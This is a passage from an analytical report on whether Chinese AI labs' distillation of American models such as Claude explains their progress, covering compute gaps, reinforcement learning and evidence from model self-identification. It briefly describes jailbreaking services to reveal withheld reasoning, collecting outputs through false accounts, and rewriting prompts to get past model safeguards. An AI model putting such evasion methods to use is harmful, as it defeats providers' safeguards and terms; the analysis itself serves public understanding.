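A June 2026 argument from inside Zyphra, an American model developer, goes further than Lambert's. According to this argument, text from another model is used mostly in mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, as cold-start data. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and another model's attempts would be the wrong material for that stage. On this account, a lab that lost access to another model would lose some early help but would still have its main source of improvement.

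The starting push matters because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. If a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a chance $p$ of succeeding, a hundred attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success when $p$ is 1 in 100, but only a 1 per cent chance when $p$ is 1 in 10,000. Cold-start data raises $p$. A lab without a teacher can raise it more slowly, a little each round, by having the model attempt many tasks, training it on the answers that pass the check, and repeating the process. DeepSeek had already shown with R1-Zero that reinforcement learning could produce reasoning without example solutions.

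Training without a teacher takes more computing power, because a model with probability $p$ of success on each attempt needs an average of $1/p$ attempts per success. In early 2025 the extra computing was probably affordable. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster* reports that R1's final run took 80 hours on 512 Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek could have paid for several times as much practice. Reinforcement learning runs have since grown much larger, and the tasks that frontier labs now care about can take an agent hours. Attempts that long are expensive even when they fail, so a teacher that makes early success more likely is now more valuable.

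On the Zyphra argument, however, getting a model's first successes is rarely what holds a lab back. Labs struggle more to build a wide variety of practice tasks, write checks that the model can't cheat, and keep a large training run stable. Their own engineers have to solve these problems, no matter where the cold-start data came from.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) weakens that answer. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model practises. Zhipu had Claude write tasks, supply solutions and implement the tests, and Xiaomi used Claude to generate data for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. If these accounts are right, an American model can help with work that the argument assumes the labs do themselves. An open model could also do much of this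 work, and the labs' engineers could do the rest, but they would be slower.

In July, Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a lab can have Claude Fable or GPT-5.6 grade its model's attempts. Lambert objected strongly, even though he would have liked to support Thompson's conclusion that contracts should not be allowed to forbid distillation. He said a big run involves tens of millions of attempts, and having a frontier model grade them all would be extremely expensive. The grading would also delay the run, and a smaller model built for the job might do it at least as well.

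The September figures make the expense look less prohibitive. Lambert recalled a figure of 20 to 40 million attempts for one American company's final run. At the average rate Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, about 1.6 million exchanges a day, grading that many would take 12 to 25 days. Lambert's point about delay still holds, since a fast grader running beside the model is much more convenient than a distant one reached through thousands of false accounts.

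Paid experts are the other proposed replacement. American labs spend billions of dollars, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, on specialists who solve problems and write down their reasoning. In a loose sense, this distils the specialists into models that Chinese labs then distil. China has plenty of mathematicians, doctors and lawyers who could do the same work. According to the Zyphra account, labs prefer to use models because people are slow, expensive and hard to manage, while the quality is much the same.

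Experts could write a lab's starting examples, but not most of its data. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning set has about 20 billion tokens, or roughly 15 billion words. At a thousand words an hour, writing that much would take 15 million hours, or a year's work for 7,500 people. A lab that could no longer distill American models would more plausibly buy a small set of difficult examples from experts and use open models, or its own older ones, to generate the rest.

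A market for such data seems to be forming in China. When Lambert and Brand visited Chinese labs in April, they were surprised by how little outside data the labs said they used, though Brand was wary of taking those answers at face value. By July they were hearing about new Chinese data companies and labs that wanted to buy. American suppliers may not remain an option. Part of Lambert's December conversation with Brand in *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026) was about whether American data companies should sell to China at all.

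### How much text the labs collected

Lambert's February article also contains the only published estimate that converts Anthropic's counts into an amount of text. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which puts the 16.4 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax at about 160 to 410 billion tokens. The table applies the same assumption to the larger September counts and compares each result with Olmo 3's 20-billion-token set.

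| Lab and disclosure | Exchanges | Tokens at Lambert's rate | Multiple of Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February | 16.4 million | 160 to 410 billion | 8 to 20 |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion | 75 to 190 |
| Moonshot, September | 23 million | 230 to 575 billion | 12 to 29 |
| DeepSeek, September | 12.1 million | 120 to 300 billion | 6 to 15 |
| Zhipu, September | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 2 to 4 |

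The upper end of the Alibaba figure is more than two thirds of the 5.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3, but the figure is probably too high as a measure of distinct text. When an agent works through a long task, each request usually repeats the history of the task so far, so the same passage can appear in dozens of exchanges. Lambert's range was also a guess about a different campaign, and the American agencies' description of billions of tokens over millions of exchanges would fit a much lower average number of tokens per exchange.

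However, the comparison with Olmo 3 holds even if the estimate is far off. Alibaba would have collected more than Olmo 3's set contains unless each exchange yielded only about 130 tokens, or a hundred words. A single reasoning trace is usually far longer, and Olmo 3's own set averages around 9,000 tokens a prompt. If Lambert's rate is right, Alibaba could have thrown away 99 per cent of what it collected and still kept 15 to 38 billion tokens, about as much as Ai2 used for all of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning.

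### Whether Lambert's judgement survives the new figures

Part of this view does not hold up. In February Lambert described DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as barely enough for a serious experiment, probably run by a small team that most of the company didn't know about, and predicted that they would have a negligible effect on its next model. He may well have been right about those exchanges, but 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks is far too many to fit that description. Lambert had also warned in February that the labs might be using American models much more than anyone had tracked, and according to Anthropic's figures they soon were.

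He had also said that it would be very reasonable to make a set like Olmo 3's ten times larger. That would be 200 billion tokens, and Alibaba's alleged total is at least seven times as large. Perhaps Alibaba used the text for more than supervised fine-tuning, or perhaps it collected far more than it needed because collecting was cheap. Either way, a shortage of Claude's outputs did not hold the labs back, so people can no longer argue that distillation did little for them because they had too few outputs.

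The rest of Lambert's case never depended on volume, which he called a crude measure of impact, but his own later estimate raises a problem for it. In July he still thought that distillation mattered less each year, because developers now do more of their training through reinforcement learning. But he also said that when OpenAI or Anthropic becomes very good at some niche, a Chinese lab takes samples to start its own data production there and gains "a few months on a specific domain". In the same conversation Brand recalled their prediction that open models would stay within a few months of the closed ones, and thought that it had largely held. If the whole lag is a few months, a lab without distillation might be twice as far behind in that domain.

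A loss of a few months would still fit the view that distillation is replaceable, as long as it happened once in each new domain and did not accumulate. The follower would depend on distillation for some of its level of capability, but would afterwards improve at nearly the same speed. The loss would fit that view less well if frontier labs kept opening new domains quickly, because the follower would lose the same few months each time.

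Lambert has since given more weight to other explanations for Chinese progress. In February he called it misleading to say that Chinese labs were substantially more efficient than Western ones. By July he was "coming around" to the idea that they get more from each dollar, though he couldn't identify why. He also believed that their access to chips outside China had increased massively over the previous six to nine months. An engineer at Moonshot had told him that costs stay low partly because the company is only trying to catch up. A lab that follows others saves on exploration even if it doesn't train on their outputs.

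After Anthropic published the September counts, Lambert and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's insights team, discussed whether distillation explains the gap (*Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness*, Lambert 2026). Lambert introduced the conversation by stressing how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading.

Some of the disagreement is about the word "distillation", which names a general training technique. In a June post, Lambert (2026) complained that frontier labs use it when their real grievance is that customers jailbreak their services, meaning that they trick a model into revealing what its provider wants to withhold, such as its reasoning. He treated how much distillation helps as a separate debate. This suggests that the two sides are partly arguing about different questions, since Anthropic can be right about the trickery even if Lambert is right about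 the benefit.

### What the accused say

DeepSeek answered OpenAI's accusation while its paper on R1 was under review at *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reports that the company's researchers told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. According to Particle.news, they also acknowledged that the base model had probably been trained on some AI-generated text from the web.

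The denial is specific, and a company that lied to a leading journal would risk its reputation. But DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, so the referees had to take its word. The denial also covers only one model and one kind of text, and does not rule out, say, DeepSeek using ordinary answers from GPT-4o elsewhere in training. It came before Anthropic's accusations, so it does not address them.

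Other companies have given outsiders less to examine. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times's questions about Anthropic's letter in June, according to Chen and Zhang. The newspaper turned instead to Tian Feng, former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that distillation was a widely used way to compress models and that Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. Moonshot's best-known reply is still its employee's post about the timing of Fable and K3.

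The Chinese government has said more. In April a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the White House's accusations groundless. The Commerce Ministry gave a longer answer on 27 July, after Washington threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. In CSET's translation, the ministry says the accusations have no actual evidence or legal backing. It also says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, and that large multinationals regard the technique as common in the industry. CSET's introductory note points out that the ministry both rejects the charge and defends the practice.

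The ministry repeated both claims on 9 September, the day after the American agencies published their advisory. According to Xinhua's English summary, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the allegation of industrial-scale distillation groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The Chinese text, in CCTV News' *商务部回应美方所谓AI蒸馏指控* (2026), includes a complaint that Xinhua's summary omits. The ministry says that some American AI companies abuse their market position by writing unfair terms, such as broad regional restrictions, into their user agreements, and that the advisory seems designed to lend those terms official support.

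The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, just as a defendant may argue both that the prosecution has proved nothing and that the act would have been legal anyway. In September the ministry denied distillation on an "industrial scale", but it did not rule out that some Chinese company had trained on Claude's outputs. Its legal point is also reasonable, since breaking a provider's terms is not necessarily illegal.

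The second claim, though, is evidence against the first. If developers all over the world distil one another's models, Chinese developers presumably do too, and the models most worth distilling have been American. The complaint about regional restrictions also weakens the first claim, because those restrictions hurt only companies that want to use American models, and the ministry would have little reason to complain if Chinese companies did not want to use them.

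The ministry's July statement makes two arguments against dependence. It says that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones, and that some already lead the world, for example in front-end coding, which produces the visible part of websites and apps. Even when the interval is short, as with Fable and K3, a lab could still use a rival's outputs in the last weeks of training. The second argument is stronger, if true, because a lab that is ahead in some skill must have got part of it from somewhere other than the model it distilled. Brand, who used Kimi K3 for his own work, also found it really good at front-end tasks, but on much of his other programming he rated it level with GPT models that were no longer OpenAI's newest.

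### Developers outside China

The ministry is right that the practice is international. Elon Musk confirmed one American case under oath while he was suing OpenAI. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that OpenAI's lawyer asked whether Musk's company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, and Musk said that AI companies generally do this. When the lawyer took that as a yes, Musk replied, "Partly." People in the industry had long assumed that American labs distil one another's models to avoid falling behind, according to *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models*.

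Musk did not say how much distillation xAI had used or for which version of its model Grok, and he had an obvious interest in describing the practice as normal. Still, xAI can buy Nvidia's best chips without breaking export rules, so a shortage of computing power can't be the only reason to distil.

Zyphra and Ai2 distil openly. The ministry says that American developers' own research reports disclose heavy distillation of Chinese models. Olmo 3's report fits that description because it discloses using traces from DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, though the ministry may not have had it in mind. DeepSeek and Alibaba gave those models away, which weakens the charge of a double standard, since Anthropic has not done the same with Claude. The practice also bears on dependence, because if American researchers can teach reasoning with Chinese models, a Chinese lab that has lost access to Claude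 can too.

American companies also build products directly on Chinese models, using open weights rather than distillation. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, described a series of such launches by prominent developers in July. Brand said he used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 for a lot of routine work because his company could run it very fast. He also recalled that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had used GLM to analyse an attack on its systems after the safeguards in GPT and Claude blocked the job.

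Lambert and Brand's best argument may come from all this borrowing. Anyone can collect the outputs of the leading Chinese open models without false accounts, usually with the reasoning visible. If training on a stronger model's text were enough to match it, any competent American developer could have caught up with GLM 5.2 by now. But Lambert reports that American companies trying to build good open models are finding it very hard to beat the Chinese ones, even on narrow, measurable tasks. This is good evidence that distillation alone won't bring a developer to the level of the model it copies. It is weaker evidence that Moonshot or Alibaba could have come as far without Claude, since they may have needed both the distilled text and the engineering that the Americans are struggling to match.

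## The view that distillation saves compute but cannot put a follower ahead

Lambert doubts that anyone can easily measure how much distillation helps a Chinese lab. In April 2026 Epoch AI, which sells no models, made a rough attempt in *Keeping up with the GPTs*. It started with computing power, or compute, because the leading American labs have far more of it than most of their rivals. Epoch AI concluded that distillation probably lets a follower reach a given level of ability with several times less compute. That would help explain how followers stay close, but Epoch AI doubts it is enough for them to catch up.

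### The size of the gap

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. MiniMax and Zhipu had to publish their accounts because they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, while Anthropic's figure is an estimate from press reports. Epoch AI's breakdown implies about $6.8 billion for Anthropic, compared with $180 million for MiniMax in nine months and $192 million for Zhipu in six. At those rates, Anthropic outspent MiniMax about 28 times and Zhipu about 18 times. Some of the money paid for answering customers' queries. For research and development alone, the ratios are about 22 and 11. These figures don't cover Alibaba, the heaviest user of Claude by Anthropic's count.

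If a model's quality depended only on compute, gaps this large would put followers years behind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At those rates, spending takes 20 to 25 months to grow tenfold, so a lab with a tenth of the compute should trail by about that long. Yet Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, and never by more than 14. The comparison is crude, since a dollar buys more compute each year and the best Chinese models may come from companies richer than MiniMax and Zhipu. Still, something other than compute seems to be making up for part of the gap.

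### Innovating and copying

Epoch AI considers three ways a poorer lab could try to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or using the leaders' models. Each closes the gap only if it helps poorer labs more than richer ones. For example, a method that doubles every lab's efficiency leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

Poorer labs also invent things. DeepSeek devised GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task, so it needs no second model to predict the score. A lab short of compute has more reason to try a risky idea that might save a lot of it, whereas a frontier lab that takes a risk on a huge training run has more to lose. But testing ideas takes compute too, and Epoch AI notes that AI labs use most of their compute for experiments. Some inventions also help more at larger scale. Richer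 labs can outbid the others for staff, paying junior researchers around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI credits OpenAI and Google with most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, and sees no reason to expect poorer labs to innovate faster. Rivals can often use what a poorer lab invents, as Ettinger and colleagues did when they built Olmo 3's reinforcement learning on GRPO.

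Followers can copy a method quickly. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins, and within seven months of its release a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, from limited public information. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it used roughly half the training compute. But a lab that learns a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, and the leader keeps working during that time. Ideas and researchers also move in both directions between leaders and followers.

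Epoch AI's other argument against copying is based on how followers spend their compute. If followers could simply copy what works, they would need fewer experiments, and the final training run that produces a released model would take a larger share of the total. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put that share at 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Zhipu. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Zhipu's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12 per cent without the final runs for its video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

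The followers also spent far less in absolute terms, which the shares don't show. On everything except final runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in a year, Zhipu about $190 million (a twenty-fourth as much) and MiniMax about $110 million (a forty-first). Unless their models were far worse than anyone suggests, the two Chinese companies must have skipped much of the work OpenAI had to do. Copying methods is an obvious way to skip it, and so is distillation, which Denain and Wu count among the ways of learning from the frontier. Epoch AI may therefore have underrated copying, but these figures can't show how much of the saving came from copying methods and how much from distillation.

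### How much distillation saves

Distillation helps a lab with less compute because another lab has already trained the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested the size of this advantage for Apple in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, pretraining students on teachers' full output probabilities with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. If a good teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary pretraining up to a compute threshold that rose with student size. If the lab also had to train the teacher, and wanted only one student from it, ordinary pretraining was the better use of compute. With enough data or compute, ordinary pretraining did at least as well as distillation, so for these small models distillation could save compute but the lab could have reached the same result without it.

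A saving of this kind is a ratio. For a given score $s$ on some test, it is

$$G(s) = \frac{C_{\text{ordinary}}(s)}{C_{\text{distilled}}(s)}$$

where each $C$ is the compute needed to reach $s$, with or without a teacher. Nobody has published both numbers for a frontier model, so Epoch AI pieced together an estimate from three comparisons.

The first uses the small Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek trained on text from R1. Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to get the same scores. The estimate was several times more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and several hundred times or beyond on MATH, a set of competition problems ("multiple orders of magnitude", in Epoch AI's words). Epoch AI thinks a difference that large between two tests is a reason not to rely on either. It also assumed that the small models had learned from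 R1's full probabilities, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning them on about 800,000 generated examples. That makes the comparison more relevant, because a customer of Claude can collect text but not full probabilities. The baseline is a bigger problem, because a follower without a teacher wouldn't try to improve its mathematics by pretraining a model hundreds of times larger. It would use reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did to make R1, and that takes far less compute.

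For a broader range of tests, Epoch AI cites Olmo 3, saying it outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Ettinger and colleagues claim only that Olmo 3 narrowed the gap to the best of those models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. The final version, Olmo 3.1, beat Qwen3 32B 78.1 to 70.9 on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, but lost 83.3 to 90.2 on a coding test and 57.5 to 67.3 on GPQA. Because the two models are about the same size, training on a sixth as many tokens does mean using roughly a sixth of the compute for pretraining.

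Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on what distillation contributed, since the Olmo team improved many other things too. That would be right if Qwen3 32B had been trained without distillation, but if Alibaba's suspected distillation of its smaller Qwen3 models extended to this one, the comparison is between two distilled models and doesn't bound the saving. The sixfold figure also leaves out the compute used to make the data. Training Olmo 3 took about 1.4 million chip-hours, and generating synthetic text for it took millions of processor-hours on other machines. The processors differ, so the hours aren't directly comparable, but generating the text evidently used up some of the compute that Ai2 saved in training. A lab that buys its text from Anthropic pays money for it instead of using its own compute.

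The last comparison is between OpenAI's main models and their "mini" versions. Based on how fast the minis run, Epoch AI thinks they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Yet people shown answers from both preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. This measures how far a developer can shrink a model, which mostly affects the cost of running it. OpenAI also had advantages no outsider has, including access to GPT-5's probabilities and unedited reasoning. People who compare two chat answers may also not notice what the smaller model has lost. Epoch AI points out that minis do noticeably worse on some benchmarks, especially those that need a lot of factual knowledge.

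Pretraining compute for one test score, training tokens across many tests, and parameters at nearly equal popularity are different quantities that can't be combined into one figure. Averaging them would be meaningless, and multiplying them would count the same benefit more than once. Epoch AI says only that they "weakly suggest" a several-fold saving across a broad set of abilities, and larger savings for a lab that cares about just a few. It guesses that the saving is less than tenfold. If the saving were fourfold, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold, but MiniMax's 22-fold gap in research and development would still be more than fivefold.

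### Limits on the saving

Even this estimate may not apply to every follower. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities, and among the students trained on R1's text, the smaller ones did perform worse. That limits what a lab can do with a small model, though it hardly affects one as large as Moonshot's Kimi K3. A distilled model may also perform better on particular benchmarks than on ordinary work, in which case its scores exaggerate the compute saved.

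The leaders could also withhold their best models, as Anthropic had already done with Mythos Preview. Lambert, in Interconnects, did not expect any leading lab to stop selling access altogether soon, because he sees it as fundamental to what these labs offer. But a lab could sell its second-best model and keep the best for its own research. That would leave followers further behind, and the lab would lose few customers.

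Epoch AI accepts Lambert's point that a lab that distills must still do its own large-scale reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute, a saving measured against pretraining becomes a less reliable measure of what a follower saves overall.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Imitating another model seems to limit how well a follower's model can perform. The White House memo of April 2026, as quoted in Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026), states that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Kratsios also wrote, according to Axios, that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models' reliability. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), Nvidia's report on a family of models, supports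 the first claim with an experiment in which the largest model, after supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, approached the performance of DeepSeek's R1 but did not exceed it.

Lambert's counterexample is the Claude Sonnet that outperformed Opus. He compares saying that distillation will always keep Chinese models behind to saying that Sonnet could never beat Opus. He still thinks it unlikely that a Chinese model will pass the American frontier this way, and says it depends a lot on release dates. The example is also weaker than it looks, because Sonnet may have beaten only the Opus that customers could buy. Lambert believes this Sonnet was version 3.5, which came out after that Opus, and that it had learned from internal versions of Opus. It may not have beaten the internal versions it learned from, and a Chinese lab has no access to those.

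Better evidence comes from experiments in which the student did more than imitate the teacher. A developer can, for example, discard the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher solves a problem on one attempt in four. In 16 independent attempts it has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once, and a student trained only on the successful solutions may learn to solve the problem more reliably than the teacher. The Olmo team did this with programming problems, collecting up to 16 answers to each from QwQ-32B and keeping those that passed tests. The method requires a good way to check answers, so it works for code and mathematics but much less well for tasks such as legal advice.

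Using several teachers could also make a student a better all-round model than any of them, for example if it learns well from one that is best at code and another that is best at science. The American agencies accuse Chinese labs of drawing on several American models in this way. But a student that only combined its teachers' strengths would still trail the best teacher in each subject.

The student usually needs further training on tasks with checkable results to pass the best teacher at its own speciality. Nvidia's largest Llama-Nemotron model eventually beat R1 on GPQA this way. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail another Nvidia model, with 14 billion parameters, which was trained first on answers from a 671-billion-parameter version of R1 and then with reinforcement learning.

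| Test | Student after imitation | Student after reinforcement learning | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 63.1 | 74.6 | 73.3 |
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2025) | 81.1 | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 34.5 | 43.1 | 57.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 68.3 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 76.0 | 77.0 | 85.0 |

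In contest programming, the student outscored a teacher nearly 50 times its size. It also scored higher on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, by 41.7 to 38.0, but it trailed on most other tests. Reinforcement learning hardly changed its scores for science and general knowledge, where a small model probably can't store all the facts that the large one does. This limit would matter less for a follower whose model was as big as its teacher.

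The teacher can remain useful during this later training. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters attempted problems itself while a teacher with 4 billion guided it. The student stayed well behind the teacher when it merely imitated this guidance, but could outperform the teacher when the correctness of its answers determined which guidance it followed more closely. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that even weaker teachers can improve stronger students in pretraining. It also reports that making the teacher stronger sometimes makes the student worse, as Busbridge and colleagues had found. So a follower that has caught up with its teacher could still learn from it. However, a frontier lab could learn from weaker models in the same way, and then followers would not be the only ones to benefit.

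There is some doubt about how much reinforcement learning adds by itself. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Reinforcement learning made models more likely to succeed at the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. Training on a stronger model's reasoning did let students solve new problems. On this evidence, a student that overtakes its teacher may mostly be applying what it learned from the teacher more reliably. But the reinforcement learning runs were short, and one coding model trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. When the Olmo team extended a run from 750 steps to 2,300, the model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and the team stopped for lack of compute while the model was still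 improving.

### Passing a model and passing the frontier

A student model can therefore outperform its teacher, at least in subjects where a program can check the answers. That doesn't put its developer ahead of the teacher's developer, which will have been training a successor in the meantime. Once a follower has learned what it can from the leader's outputs, it has to improve its model faster than the leader does to get ahead. Much of that improvement comes from reinforcement learning and experiments, which both need the compute that the follower lacks.

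The record so far fits this account. According to Epoch AI's index of capabilities, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Uren (2026) reports in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that DeepSeek described its V4 model as about three to six months behind the frontier. Uren, who favours stronger export controls, adds that V4 was late because DeepSeek first tried and failed to train it on Huawei's chips. But this evidence doesn't show that distillation is holding Chinese labs back, because a shortage of compute would keep them behind whether they distilled or not.

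Epoch AI does not rule out a follower leaping ahead with a breakthrough as large as reasoning models, but considers this less likely while the compute gap persists. Since April, the gap has grown for at least one company, MiniMax. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development in the first half of the year, 139 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 卜's article *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Even if MiniMax had spent all of that on compute, along with the $96 million it cost to provide its services, Anthropic would have been spending about 50 times as much per quarter, up from 28 times in 2025.

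Chinese chips are unlikely to close the compute gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. A several-fold saving from distillation would have to keep growing just to keep MiniMax from falling further behind.

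## Whether a finished model shows what it was trained on

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu release the weights of many of their models, so outsiders can test them directly instead of relying on what Anthropic or the US government reports about customer accounts. Such tests could settle at least part of the dispute if a model's answers or output probabilities show which other models' text it learned from.

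### Models that give the wrong name

The best-known evidence comes from asking a model who it is. After Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treats this as a signal that Moonshot had trained it on data from Anthropic. DeepSeek's V3 has called itself ChatGPT, and *Some models don't identify with their official name* quotes a line from V3's reasoning: "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly."

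A model can learn to call itself ChatGPT or Claude even if its developer never distilled either one. People have posted huge numbers of conversations with ChatGPT and Claude on the web, and a developer who collects web pages for pretraining collects those too. A model trained on them learns that "I'm ChatGPT" is a common reply to "Who are you?"

For *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a researcher asked 190 models short questions about their identity in eight languages, without the hidden instructions in which a provider often tells a model its name. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in less than 1 per cent of its answers. A Claude model said it was Alibaba's Qwen when asked in Chinese, and one asked in Russian said it was DeepSeek-V3. A Google model said in Japanese that it was GPT-4o. A wrong name doesn't prove distillation, because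 by that standard Anthropic would have distilled models from the same companies it accuses of distilling Claude.

A model that keeps giving the same wrong name is better evidence. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 got their names wrong, they said Claude 95 to 100 per cent of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 per cent of its answers, but those answers included more than a dozen names, which looks more like confusion. Ai2's Olmo chat models consistently call themselves ChatGPT. Ai2 did train Olmo 3 on text from OpenAI's models, but the name doesn't show that it also used text from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models.

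Kimi K3 shows how quickly this evidence can disappear. In tests for *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, K3 claimed to be Claude in 4 of 10 answers on 17 July. Three days later it did so in none of 40, and the testers suspected a fix on Moonshot's servers. They also describe a study by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who found that most of K3's claims came from one way of phrasing the question. When he wrote the start of K3's answer for it, K3 could complete it with dated version labels such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101", which real Claude models never give for themselves. These labels are more specific than a name, but programmers write them into any software that calls Claude, so K3 could have learned them from public code. A model that learned only from the web might also call itself Claude. One reader pointed out that a distiller can replace "Claude" with its own model's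 name before training, so a carefully distilled model might never make the claim.

The same testers looked for effects beyond the name by telling models "You are Claude" and measuring what changed. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 normally gave uncensored answers to 17 per cent of politically sensitive questions about China, and as Claude it gave them to 85 per cent. But much of this effect also appeared when GLM was told that a Western lab had developed it. On another set of questions, GLM as Claude used em dashes in 93 per cent of its responses and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used none, so GLM seems to have learned a stereotype of Claude. Kimi K3 hardly changed when told it was Claude. Sonnet introduced 88 per cent of its answers with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", compared with 11 per cent for K3. The testers did not regard any of this as proof of distillation. The results don't rule out distillation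 by K3's developer, Moonshot, either, because a model could learn to write code from Claude without picking up its manner of speaking.

### Similar answers

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify such clues. Most of the team worked at Chinese institutions, including the AI developer 01.AI. They gave GPT-4o and eleven other models or versions the same prompts in general reasoning, mathematics and conversation. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how closely each answer resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and detail.

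| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| An earlier version of GPT-4o | 4.24 |
| Qwen-Max (Alibaba) | 4.17 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 |
| GLM-4-Plus (Zhipu) | 4.05 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4.05 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 3.88 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 |
| Doubao-Pro (ByteDance) | 3.72 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 3.63 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models were highly distilled, with Claude, Gemini and Doubao as exceptions. The ranking is plausible, but models can also answer alike because their developers used the same web pages and public datasets or rewarded the same style. Claude scores 3.74 for similarity to GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-V3 scores only 0.36 higher. Nobody knows how much distillation would produce that difference. To check the measure, the team fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the evaluation data, and its similarity score on one set of prompts rose from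 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three. This shows that training can raise the score, but not that a high score must come from training on GPT-4o's outputs.

Their other score measured how often a model got its own identity wrong. A program repeatedly rewrote prompts to get past the model's safeguards, and the strict version of the score was the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known model. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max both scored 0.25. But Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.21 before Alibaba tuned it for conversation and 0.00 afterwards. That tuning can't have changed what Alibaba used in pretraining, so the drop shows only that Alibaba had taught the model its name. The untuned Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.29, higher than DeepSeek-V3, although the tuned version was the least similar to GPT-4o of all the models tested.

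### Comparing a model with its predecessor

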